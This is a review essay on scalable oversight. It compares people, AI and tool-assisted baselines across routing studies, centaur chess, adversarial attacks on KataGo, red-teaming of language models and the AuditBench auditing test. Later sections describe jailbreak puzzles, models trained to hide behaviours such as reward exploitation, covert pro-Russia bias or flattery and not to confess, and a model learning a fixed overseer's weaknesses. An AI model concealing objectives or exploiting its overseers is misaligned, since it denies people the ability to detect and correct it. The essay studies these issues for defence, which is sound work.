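| | Fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) | Mixed questions (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
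| People, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, its least confident items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People, the same items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Routing, all items | 89.3% | 69.3% |

People were worse than the AI overall in both studies. In fact-checking, though, their accuracy fell much less than the AI's on sentences that were difficult for the AI, so they were the better judges of an identifiable group of sentences.

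Giving people the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, raised the accuracy of their majority vote on those 280 sentences to 84.5% and the overall score to 91.3%. In the later round with more practised raters, routing without that evidence scored 90.3%.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave one of the best results on the same sentences they used to report performance, which makes the method look a little better than it is. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. The more important limitation is that the result comes from a single task, on which the AI's confidence was already well calibrated.

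The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports another encouraging case. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of medical professionals and AI models were significantly more accurate than either alone, because the two make different kinds of errors. These groups pooled everyone's answers, so nobody had to decide in advance whom to trust on a particular case. The people also had relevant training, whereas Xu and colleagues recruited laypeople and acknowledge that experts might have given quite different results.

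### A larger test on safety tasks

If the problem in the mixed-question study was that the AI was too far ahead, people should have more to contribute when the two are more closely matched. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) selected 3,957 items on which both people and AI made plenty of mistakes. The tasks included spotting lies by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. The study compared the judgments of 416 people with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

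People working without the study's AI assistance scored 62.5% and Sonnet scored 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so perfect routing, which sends each item to whichever would get it right, would have reached 78.0%. People also seemed to add more than a second AI would, because perfect routing between a model and people reached 78–79% on the test items, compared with 75% between the two models, which tended to make the same errors. Some of this advantage comes from lucky guesses, but people were nearly as accurate as the models, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

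Real routers captured almost none of the possible gain. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, even the best-performing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Routing by the content of each item kept more of people's correct answers than one of the confidence measures did, but it also discarded more of the AI's correct answers.

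Help from an AI made participants less accurate on the items that the AI got wrong. Some participants saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Dividing tasks with Gemini raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, while accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

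Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items. If people get 36.7% of those right, they can correct errors on 12.7% of all items. If they get only 20.6% right, this falls to 7.1%, and the best possible score drops from 78.0% to 72.4%. An assistant can therefore leave people's overall accuracy unchanged and still prevent almost half of the corrections they could have made.

Similarly, people without help correctly judged 89.7% of one set of detailed unsafe plans, but with help they judged only 81.2% or 84.9% correctly, depending on the method. Help made them more accurate on safe plans, but for an overseer trying to prevent harm, that doesn't make up for missing more of the unsafe ones.

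Shi and colleagues didn't establish that participants were randomly assigned to the different kinds of help, so the assistance may not have caused all of these differences. But the pattern matches the earlier experiments, in which people who saw an AI's verdict became worse at catching its errors.

The study also shows how easily a baseline can go wrong. On one task, the researchers at first had about seven unassisted answers per question and about three assisted ones. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the extra voters made the unassisted group look better and reversed the apparent effect of the help. The researchers corrected the imbalance before reporting their results. Reports of a human baseline should therefore include how many people contributed to each answer and what tools they had.

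### Ruling out answers

A person may be able to contribute without answering the question. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease but can rule out a heart condition. They show how to measure an AI's accuracy from judgments like this.

For each multiple-choice question, they pick one option at random and ask a specialist in that field whether it is the answer. If the specialist says no, they check whether the AI avoided that option. Suppose there are K options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one in a fraction q of cases. Then:

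estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. An AI that guesses would avoid it 75% of the time, and the formula correctly gives 25%.

However, each judgment carries less information than a full answer. At 70% accuracy, Yin and colleagues' formula requires nearly four times as many of these judgments as full answers for the same precision. The specialists must also be right about their own fields. The result is mainly an average, so an overseer can use it to decide how far to trust the AI in general, but it identifies a particular error only when the AI chooses the option that a specialist ruled out.

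### Who judges research better?

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. Two studies from August 2026 looked at alignment research, where the overseer often has no answer key, and their results seem to conflict.

The first paper, *TASTE*, found that people were better judges than AI models. Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two research proposals experienced AI safety researchers would prefer. On 92 pairs, the researchers themselves agreed with the preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others did no better than chance.

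Even the 60% may be partly luck. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs, and if all 19 had been guessing, the best would be expected to score about 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved similarly when it rated proposals one at a time. Guessing doesn't easily explain these improvements.

The human score also needs careful interpretation, because a judgment counted as right when other researchers agreed with it. There was no independent test of which proposal would lead to better research. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with colleagues only 53% of the time, which is about chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments made with strong confidence. Requiring a large difference between the two proposals' scores raised it further. The 77%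 therefore describes the cases in which researchers had a clear opinion, and people have an obvious advantage at predicting other people's opinions.

Before the discussions, each researcher had only 90 minutes to rate five groups of three proposals, or about six minutes per proposal. One online reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered view.

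Still, the models erred systematically by putting too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though their instructions warned against this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. A person who knows about this bias could correct for it.

In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce problems such as deception and flattery in small open models. They also paid 28 experienced safety researchers for up to eight hours' work to come up with ideas. The safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven.

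The human researchers could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up their ideas, but the ideas had to be their own. More importantly, they never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The automated researchers worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours, testing one method after another and reading each other's results. Being able to experiment was the agents' greatest advantage, and the human baseline didn't include it.

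The best automated method for each problem was picked from roughly 150, while people submitted about four ideas per problem. Even if human and automated scores fell on the same bell curve, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average, purely because of the extra attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

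They also tested whether people could help by setting the direction. In 30 runs, the automated researchers started from a human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own. The two groups performed about equally well. This is better evidence that the person added little, since both groups could experiment. But all the automated researchers had read the same survey of earlier human research, and those given a human idea could abandon it after a fair try, so the experiment shows only that one more human suggestion didn't help.

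People had already made their main contribution by then. They had chosen which problems to work on and inspected examples by hand to check that each benchmark measured the right thing. The benchmarks could then score every method without anyone judging whether it looked promising. *TASTE* deals with research that has no such score. The automated researchers would need someone to tell them which ideas were good in that kind of research, and the models Baig and colleagues tested were bad at predicting what experienced researchers would say.

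## What happened to human-computer chess teams as engines improved?

A person with a chess computer could once beat the best computers playing alone. Chess engines, the programs that search for good moves and rate them, have since improved so much that the person adds little measurable benefit, though the teams still play extremely well. The experiments on human–AI judging each tested people with a few models over a short period, while the chess record covers nearly thirty years on one task, during which engines went from roughly the level of the best human players to far above it.

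In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Kasparov responded by suggesting that people and computers play as partners. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) described the goal as better chess than anyone had managed before, "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". In June 1998 he played the first such match, in León, Spain, against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5, and the match ended 3–3.

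Kasparov called chess between human–computer teams "advanced chess", and players call the teams centaurs. Freestyle chess, which began with a fast online tournament in August 2004, allowed any kind of help. An entrant could be a grandmaster with a laptop, a group of friends with several computers, or an engine playing alone. Freestyle tournaments therefore had both a tool-assisted baseline and an AI-alone baseline.

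### Two amateurs with three computers

A much bigger freestyle tournament, with $20,000 in prizes, took place in 2005. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. They beat a team led by the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5–1.5 in the final. Some grandmasters in the tournament were rated about 1,000 points above them. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points lower has an expected score of about 0.3%, so the amateurs' unaided ratings predicted almost nothing about how they would do with computers.

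Stephen's team described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked up to three candidate moves, based on their own experience or on what the engines agreed on. Each of them analysed different lines, and they compared the engines' assessments of the promising ones. They also chose openings they had prepared. Before the game that decided the final, Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of online games between engines. This preparation saved time that they later spent exploring the position. On move 23 they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first, because another move did more to disrupt Dobrov's only sensible plan.

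strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer* reports Kasparov's conclusion that "weak human + machine + better process" can beat a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The evidence for this is thin, because the final consisted of one win and three draws. "Weak" also describes only how the amateurs played without computers. They knew their openings well and had learned how each engine judged different kinds of position, which mattered more in this tournament than unaided skill. Similarly, someone choosing people for an assisted oversight experiment should probably test them with the tools.

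Hydra, a chess supercomputer in Abu Dhabi, was the strongest machine in the tournament, but both its entries went out early. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) called this "the shocker of the event". The version playing alone scored 3.5 out of 8, and the version with human help scored 4. Operator mistakes and program faults were partly to blame. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* adds that a grandmaster using a lesser machine "completely outclassed" the only engine that advanced without human help.

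Later that month, Hydra beat Michael Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, who had no computer, 5.5–0.5. But it lost to Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster whose rating in ordinary chess peaked at 2128. Correspondence players have days for each move, and Nickel could consult other engines. He won both games of a six-month match, then drew a third game against a newer version of Hydra in December 2005. This is the most encouraging chess result for scalable oversight, because a person with weaker engines and plenty of time beat a stronger machine.

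### Engines catch up

Engines playing alone were soon qualifying for finals as often as human-computer teams. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) covers the qualifying stage of the sixth event in the series where the amateurs had won. About half of the 112 entrants let their engines play automatically, as did five of the ten qualifiers, including the one in first place. The other five qualifiers were human-computer teams, but one of these players had been too busy to take part in more than two of his games. Engines playing alone had also made up four of the eight finalists in the second event, in April 2006.

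Qualifying results don't isolate what people added, because computing power varied. The engine that placed first in the 2007 qualifying ran on 32 processors. People also contributed more in the finals, where they knew their opponents in advance and could prepare. Vasik Rajlich, who had written the engine Rybka, won the 2007 final as a centaur.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared the moves of teams and computers, using a 2013 engine to judge play from the freestyle events of 2005–2008 and from computer-only events in the same years. Teams accounted for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the judging engine's first choice. But their average error was slightly larger than that of the computers, some of which had more time per game. The match rate may overstate the teams' strength, because a team that plays whatever several engines agree on will tend to match another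 engine too, even if its moves are no better.

The clearest head-to-head figures come from a 2014 tournament with 30 entrants. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported that after 18 of 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against engines playing alone, drawn 59 and lost 13, a score of 55.7%. The centaurs had White more often, which is an advantage. If they had played each colour equally often and scored at the same rate with each, their score would have been about 54.4%, a lead of about 30 Elo points. Even the 55.7% could be luck, since the margin of error on 96 games is about six percentage points. Against one private engine running on powerful hardware, centaurs won four games, lost four and drew 22.

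According to Nickel, people could still decide how long to think about a position, look more deeply at critical lines, compare engines, choose between moves that an engine rated equally, and apply general knowledge of chess structures. They could also target a particular engine's known weaknesses, as people have since done to beat Go programs far stronger than themselves. But they also made operating mistakes, misread the analysis, used up time, and sometimes interrupted an engine before it could find the best move.

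In one game from this tournament, Erdogan Günes missed a win because he trusted his engines too much. Several of them rated both the winning move and a quieter one as draws, and he chose the quieter one. His opponent, who was running the engine Komodo, saw the danger while Günes was thinking. In later tests, the engine Stockfish needed three minutes to find the winning move, and Houdini needed 80 minutes to show any sign of it. Günes could have found the win by using a different engine or waiting longer, but he had no signal that this position needed either.

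By 2017 the centaurs' lead had almost disappeared. The engine Zor won that year's $20,000 freestyle event, and the best centaur came third. About 89% of games were draws, according to *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, an online discussion. Ozymandias, in *$20,000 ICUC*, agreed that a centaur plays better than an engine but called the gap between the best of each "negligible". Another participant said most wins came from errors in prepared openings or from games against a few weak entrants, some of whom were mostly playing as centaurs. A third participant still believed he did better as a centaur, because he could use his own opening analysis and pick attacking moves where Stockfish misjudged a position.

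Software has since taken over the job of choosing between engines too. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes a program that combines up to ten systems, each trained for a different strategy, and switches when one gets stuck. The program was built from DeepMind's AlphaZero and played better than AlphaZero alone. So part of what centaurs gained probably came from having several different engines rather than a person. The same could be true in oversight experiments. If a reviewer with three AI tools beats each tool separately, a program combining the three might do as well without the reviewer.

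### Correspondence chess now

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines, and its world championship finals have become steadily less decisive. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the 32nd with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* give the margins for two of the finals in between.

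| World championship final | Winner's wins minus losses |
|---|---|
| 5th | 12 |
| 24th | 6 |
| 29th (2015–2018) | 3 |
| 32nd (began 2020) | 2 |
| 33rd (2022–2025) | 1 |

Even the last figure is misleading. ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) states that 126 of the 136 games in the 33rd final were draws, and that the other ten were wins only because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the tournament. The ten players who received those wins share the title. The next annual report, Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), states that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished and that all of those were draws.

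Draws make it hard to tell whether people still contribute anything. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the draw rate at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments. A player who draws 98% of their games and wins the rest scores 51%, a lead of only seven Elo points. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, once both sides stop making losing mistakes, further skill has no effect on the result.

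Edwards gives a possible example of skill that the results don't show. In one game from his world final, he worked out a four-step plan to force an opponent's pawn down the board and then rearrange his own pieces into what he thought would be a winning position. The first steps took dozens of moves. He believed he could force the next pawn advance, but it would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. He tried something else and drew. Nobody knows whether the plan would have worked. Edwards thinks slow manoeuvring like this may be the main hope left for human players.

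Before the latest engines, the human contribution was easier to see. In an earlier game, engines preferred a move that left Edwards a pawn ahead. He rejected it because he recognised that his opponent could block the pawn and draw the endgame, and he found an alternative that won. The engines had not searched far enough ahead to detect the difference.

In November 2025, Nickel began testing a scoring system that distinguishes between draws. A win scores 5–0 and an equal draw 2–2, but if one player has more pieces left (weighted by value), the draw scores 3–1 in that player's favour. One reader objected that the side with fewer pieces is sometimes winning. The new scores might separate better teams from worse ones, but they wouldn't measure what people add to their engines, because every entrant in the tournament is a person using an engine. To measure that, the organisers would need some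 entries that always played an engine's first choice.

### The champion without an engine

An unaided player now has almost no chance. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, gives Stockfish a rating of about 3653. The highest rating that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best player in history, has reached is 2882, according to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. With a gap of 771 points, Carlsen's expected score is:

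1 / (1 + 10^(771/400)) ≈ 1.2%

That equals one draw and 42 losses in 43 games. The figure is only a rough guide because engines get their ratings mainly by playing other engines.

If Carlsen had his own copy of Stockfish, on the same hardware, and played every move it suggested, he would score about 50%. The tool-assisted baseline would be more than forty times the unaided one. The whole gain would come from deferring to the engine, so a beginner who copied the moves accurately would do just as well.

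### How well chess compares with oversight

Chess teams produce moves, whereas overseers judge what an AI has produced. Judging might be easier, since a player can often see why a strong reply works once an engine shows it, even if they would never have found it themselves. But people in chess teams were already judging when they chose between engines' suggestions, and they lost their advantage at that too. Some good moves also have no explanation that a person could follow. Regan describes computer-generated tables of perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, in which one forced win takes 545 moves.

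Chess made it unusually easy to learn when to trust a tool. Engines aren't designed to mislead their users, and every game has a clear result, so Cramton and Stephen could learn their engines' weaknesses over hundreds of games. An AI overseer often never finds out whether an approved answer was right, and a deceptive model could behave well whenever someone is likely to check. People may therefore find it harder to improve accuracy in AI oversight than they did in chess.

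AI oversight may also need a person with trustworthy motives, even one who doesn't improve accuracy. This need doesn't arise in chess, because nobody doubts that Stockfish is trying to win.

Correspondence players can also use much the same engines as their opponents. An overseer's tools may be weaker than the overseen model. If so, Nickel's match with Hydra is a closer comparison than the recent run of draws. But he needed six months to win two games, and by 2014 centaurs were only scoring evenly against an engine running on powerful hardware.

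avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, reports a prediction by the writer Gwern that no useful human–machine combination will last more than ten years before the person becomes a liability. Chess fits this loosely. Centaurs clearly had an advantage in 2005, had at most a small one in 2014 and had almost none by 2017. One reply questioned whether results from games with limited options and no hidden information apply elsewhere. That seems a fair objection to the ten-year figure, since work such as auditing a company's code has neither feature. It is a weaker objection to the general pattern, which also appeared in the fact-checking and question-answering experiments, where people had less to add when the AI was further ahead.

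The chess record supports using a tool-assisted baseline to estimate how strong an overseer will be. Anyone who judged human chess by Carlsen's 1.2% would badly underestimate what a person with an engine can do. But the assisted score doesn't show whether the person is still needed to achieve it. Freestyle organisers could see the human contribution shrinking because engines also entered alone. Correspondence chess has no engine-only entries, so its results can't show how much today's grandmasters add to their engines.

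## Can automated adversaries help people find the failures of stronger systems?

Automated adversaries have found flaws that people had missed for years, even in systems far stronger than any person. An automated adversary is a program that searches for inputs or situations in which another system fails. It helps most when a failure is obvious, such as a lost game. When people have to judge whether something counts as a failure, tools help less and sometimes mislead them.

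Chess teams used engines to find good moves, but an overseer has to find the bad moves of a system that usually plays better than the overseer does. The clearest test of whether a program can help with this comes from Go.

### A poor Go player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human player. They could run KataGo on any position and see its output, but they did not use the weights, the numbers inside its neural network. During a game, their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

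Strong Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead had their adversary play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When it planned a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's reply. The adversary began with random play and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the strongest version with increasing search time.

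The first flaw they found involved passing, which ends a game of Go when both players do it. The adversary learned to create positions in which KataGo passed too early and lost on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

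They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a deeper flaw. The adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them with a ring of its own stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human player would see the danger much earlier.

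Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

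The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. But KataGo is far stronger than amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single scale of strength can fit all three results. A much weaker overseer may therefore still have a way to expose a stronger system, even when the Elo gap is large. Unfortunately, an overseer with a comfortable lead may also have a blind spot that a weaker model can exploit.

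### Discovering a failure and using it

People had already studied KataGo closely. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used it for practice and analysis since its release in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either flaw. Discovering the ring attack took the equivalent of about six years of computing on a single graphics processor.

The adversary's strategy was much easier to use than to find. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program, the strongest available on a popular Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

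The attack also worked on other programs, though less well when the adversary carried it out. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo. The best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so it often predicted them wrongly. Pelrine, who had learned the idea behind the attack, also beat Leela Zero, at a setting where even top professionals normally lose. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

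People may therefore need a tool to discover a failure but not to exploit it. In 2021, anyone asked whether an unaided person could beat KataGo would have said no. By 2023 the answer was yes, even though KataGo had become stronger and nobody had become much better at ordinary Go. An unaided baseline therefore depends partly on what people have already learned from tools.

An overseer can more easily justify an expensive automated search if human reviewers can reuse what it finds. Suppose an automated adversary discovers that a coding model mishandles dates in programs that use more than one time zone. The company pays for the search once, and every reviewer can then check for that mistake by hand. But the knowledge can go out of date when developers retrain the model, and it is just as useful to someone who wants to exploit the mistake.

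The method also relied on KataGo staying the same while the adversary practised against it. Irving used Go to warn that a model trained against an overseer who never changes will learn that overseer's weaknesses. In the KataGo experiment, the stronger system was the one that couldn't adapt. Developers have this advantage over their own models before release, because they can freeze a copy and attack it as often as they like. An outside auditor has it only if the developer allows enough access.

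### Attempts to repair Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired program, using about half as much computing power as the original training, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

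Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence more thoroughly. The first was the developer's own, which by then included more ring positions. For the second, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from the kind of neural network KataGo uses.

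None of them held up against new adversaries:

| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 version of KataGo had even trained on positions from two of the team's earlier adversaries. One had found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and revives a group it had already killed. That adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more.

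The defences made attacks harder. The original adversary had won 97% of its games, while the new ones won fewer and mostly needed long training. After nine rounds, the defended program reliably beat every adversary it had practised against, given at least a little search. But Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that had not taken part in those rounds. With less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, it learned another ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

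To a person, these ring attacks look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues note that even novices can easily be taught the defence. The programs, however, apparently learned each variation separately. So a person who loses every ordinary game to KataGo can still judge one type of position better than it does. This kind of contribution was hard to find in the experiments on human–AI judging, and here people needed the adversary's help to discover where their judgment was better.

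In the nine-round arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that finding varied attacks with less computing power might eventually make a full defence possible. They also suggest training programs against a population of different opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of that approach in a fighting game. The resulting players were harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a newly trained opponent still beat each of them more than half the time. People could also beat them fairly consistently by defending and throwing well-timed low kicks, so finding a weakness in that game did not require an automated adversary.

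### A tool for finding dangerous text

Language models can fail in many more ways than programs that only play Go. The rules of Go determine when a program has failed, but often only a person can judge whether a language model has.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how much a tool helps people search for such failures. They trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt, and paid contractors to write ones that it would let through. Some contractors could only type and check the classifier's score. Others had a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

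The researchers then trained the classifier on the failures people had found and timed the search again. This is how long contractors took, on average, to find one failure:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on failures | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After training on failures | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

In an eight-hour day, a contractor would find about 24 failures in the original classifier without the tool and 37 with it, compared with 11 and 18 in the improved classifier. The tool helped by a similar proportion each time, perhaps slightly more against the improved classifier, though the estimate of 44 minutes per failure there without the tool is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 31 to 67 minutes). The tool didn't fully make up for the improvement in the classifier, because contractors using it still took longer to find each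 failure than contractors without it had taken with the original.

An ordinary test would not have shown the improvement. On randomly chosen text, each version let through 2 of 2,447 injuries at the strict settings the researchers chose for actual use, even though people took twice as long to find a failure in the improved version.

The tool could lower the classifier's score, but the contractors had to judge for themselves whether the text still described an injury. Results from another method show why that judgment mattered. The language model GPT-3 reworded failures that people had already found, which produced a lot of material quickly, and the researchers kept only the rewordings that got past the classifier. People who read these judged just 21% to contain an injury, compared with 62% of the text that contractors wrote with the tool.

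Ziegler and colleagues did not eliminate failures, and they later said their first public account of the project had been too positive. Their experiment is still one of the few that timed people doing the same search with and without a tool, then repeated the comparison after the target improved.

### People, programs and both together

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The largest comparison of manual and automated red-teaming is *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles from Crucible, a website where users try to get past a language model's protections. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the site.

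Users who worked entirely by hand eventually solved 47.6% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 76.9% for those who used automation throughout and 63.1% for those who combined the two. When users working by hand succeeded, they were often quicker, sometimes more than five times as fast.

Users chose their own methods, so this result isn't good evidence that people get in the way of the programs, as they did in the studies where an AI was the better judge. Someone who solves a puzzle quickly by hand has no need to automate, while someone who gets stuck may write a script and so move into the combined group, which would then contain an unusual number of hard puzzles. People who can write such scripts may also be better attackers to begin with. Only about 5% of cases involved automation, and Mulla and colleagues had to infer it from signs such as the speed and regularity of messages.

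The automated approach still needed a person to choose a puzzle, write or adapt the program and decide what it should try. The 76.9% is therefore a tool-assisted baseline, and the study has no AI-alone baseline to compare with it.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with 71 students, most of whom had never red-teamed. Each student spent 12 minutes looking for failures in an AI shopping assistant without help and 12 minutes doing so with a set of AI agents. The order varied between students. One agent suggested messages to send, another pointed out possible failures in the replies, and a third drafted reports.

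With the agents, the average success rate per student rose from 4.0% of messages to 14.2%. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and the other 35 found nothing with or without them. Students also tried more types of approach with the agents, about 3.3 each instead of 2.5, though as a group they had already tried every type without them.

Some students seem to have learned from the suggestions, much as Pelrine learned from the adversary's games. Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when the agents were available, compared with 4.4% when they weren't. This difference may overstate the learning, because the students who chose to write their own messages may have been more capable. A few students also reported that the suggestions narrowed their thinking and that they began to imitate the style.

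The agents were much less helpful for judging what had been found. The agent that pointed out failures flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, although the study counted only 51 as successful attacks. Some of the other flags may have been real problems of a kind the student wasn't looking for, but several students complained that it flagged harmless replies. Even so, the students' label for the type of failure matched the agent's in 96% of the flagged exchanges, and they submitted 150 of the 160 agent-drafted reports unchanged.

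The students found more failures with AI help, but they mostly deferred to the AI on what the failures were. The agents and the shopping assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so they were more likely to share blind spots. Park and colleagues did not test the agents alone, so it is unclear what the students added.

Red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said they rarely used automated tools and widely distrusted them. In most manual red-teaming, people still write the attacks, which is the part programs do fastest. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists 17 projects in which people wrote the attacks and four in which they evaluated results. Ziegler and colleagues' false alarms and Park and colleagues' unedited reports both suggest that careful people are needed more to evaluate results than to write attacks.

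### Auditing a model for a hidden flaw

A red-teamer usually knows what a failure would look like, but an alignment auditor may not, because the task is to discover whether a model has some unwanted tendency that nobody has described. Researchers test auditors by planting such a tendency in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one such test in 2025, and three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward.

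Games like this are hard to repeat, since people can't search for a secret once they know it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was auditing and usually had one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

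| Help available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| One of three sampling tools, which the agent operated itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same tools, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Having a tool made almost no difference in the second row, and in the last two rows the agent did worse than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even tools that turned up good evidence when tested separately could fail to help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

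They give three explanations. First, the agent often didn't use its tools. One sampling tool went unused in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Second, tools distracted the agent. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as much as usual, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Third, the agent sometimes had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and Petri's summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

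However, Petri's transcripts produced some large gains that the averages don't show. With them, the agent detected a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, detections fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with the transcripts. Two investigators with different tools might therefore find more between them than one investigator with both.

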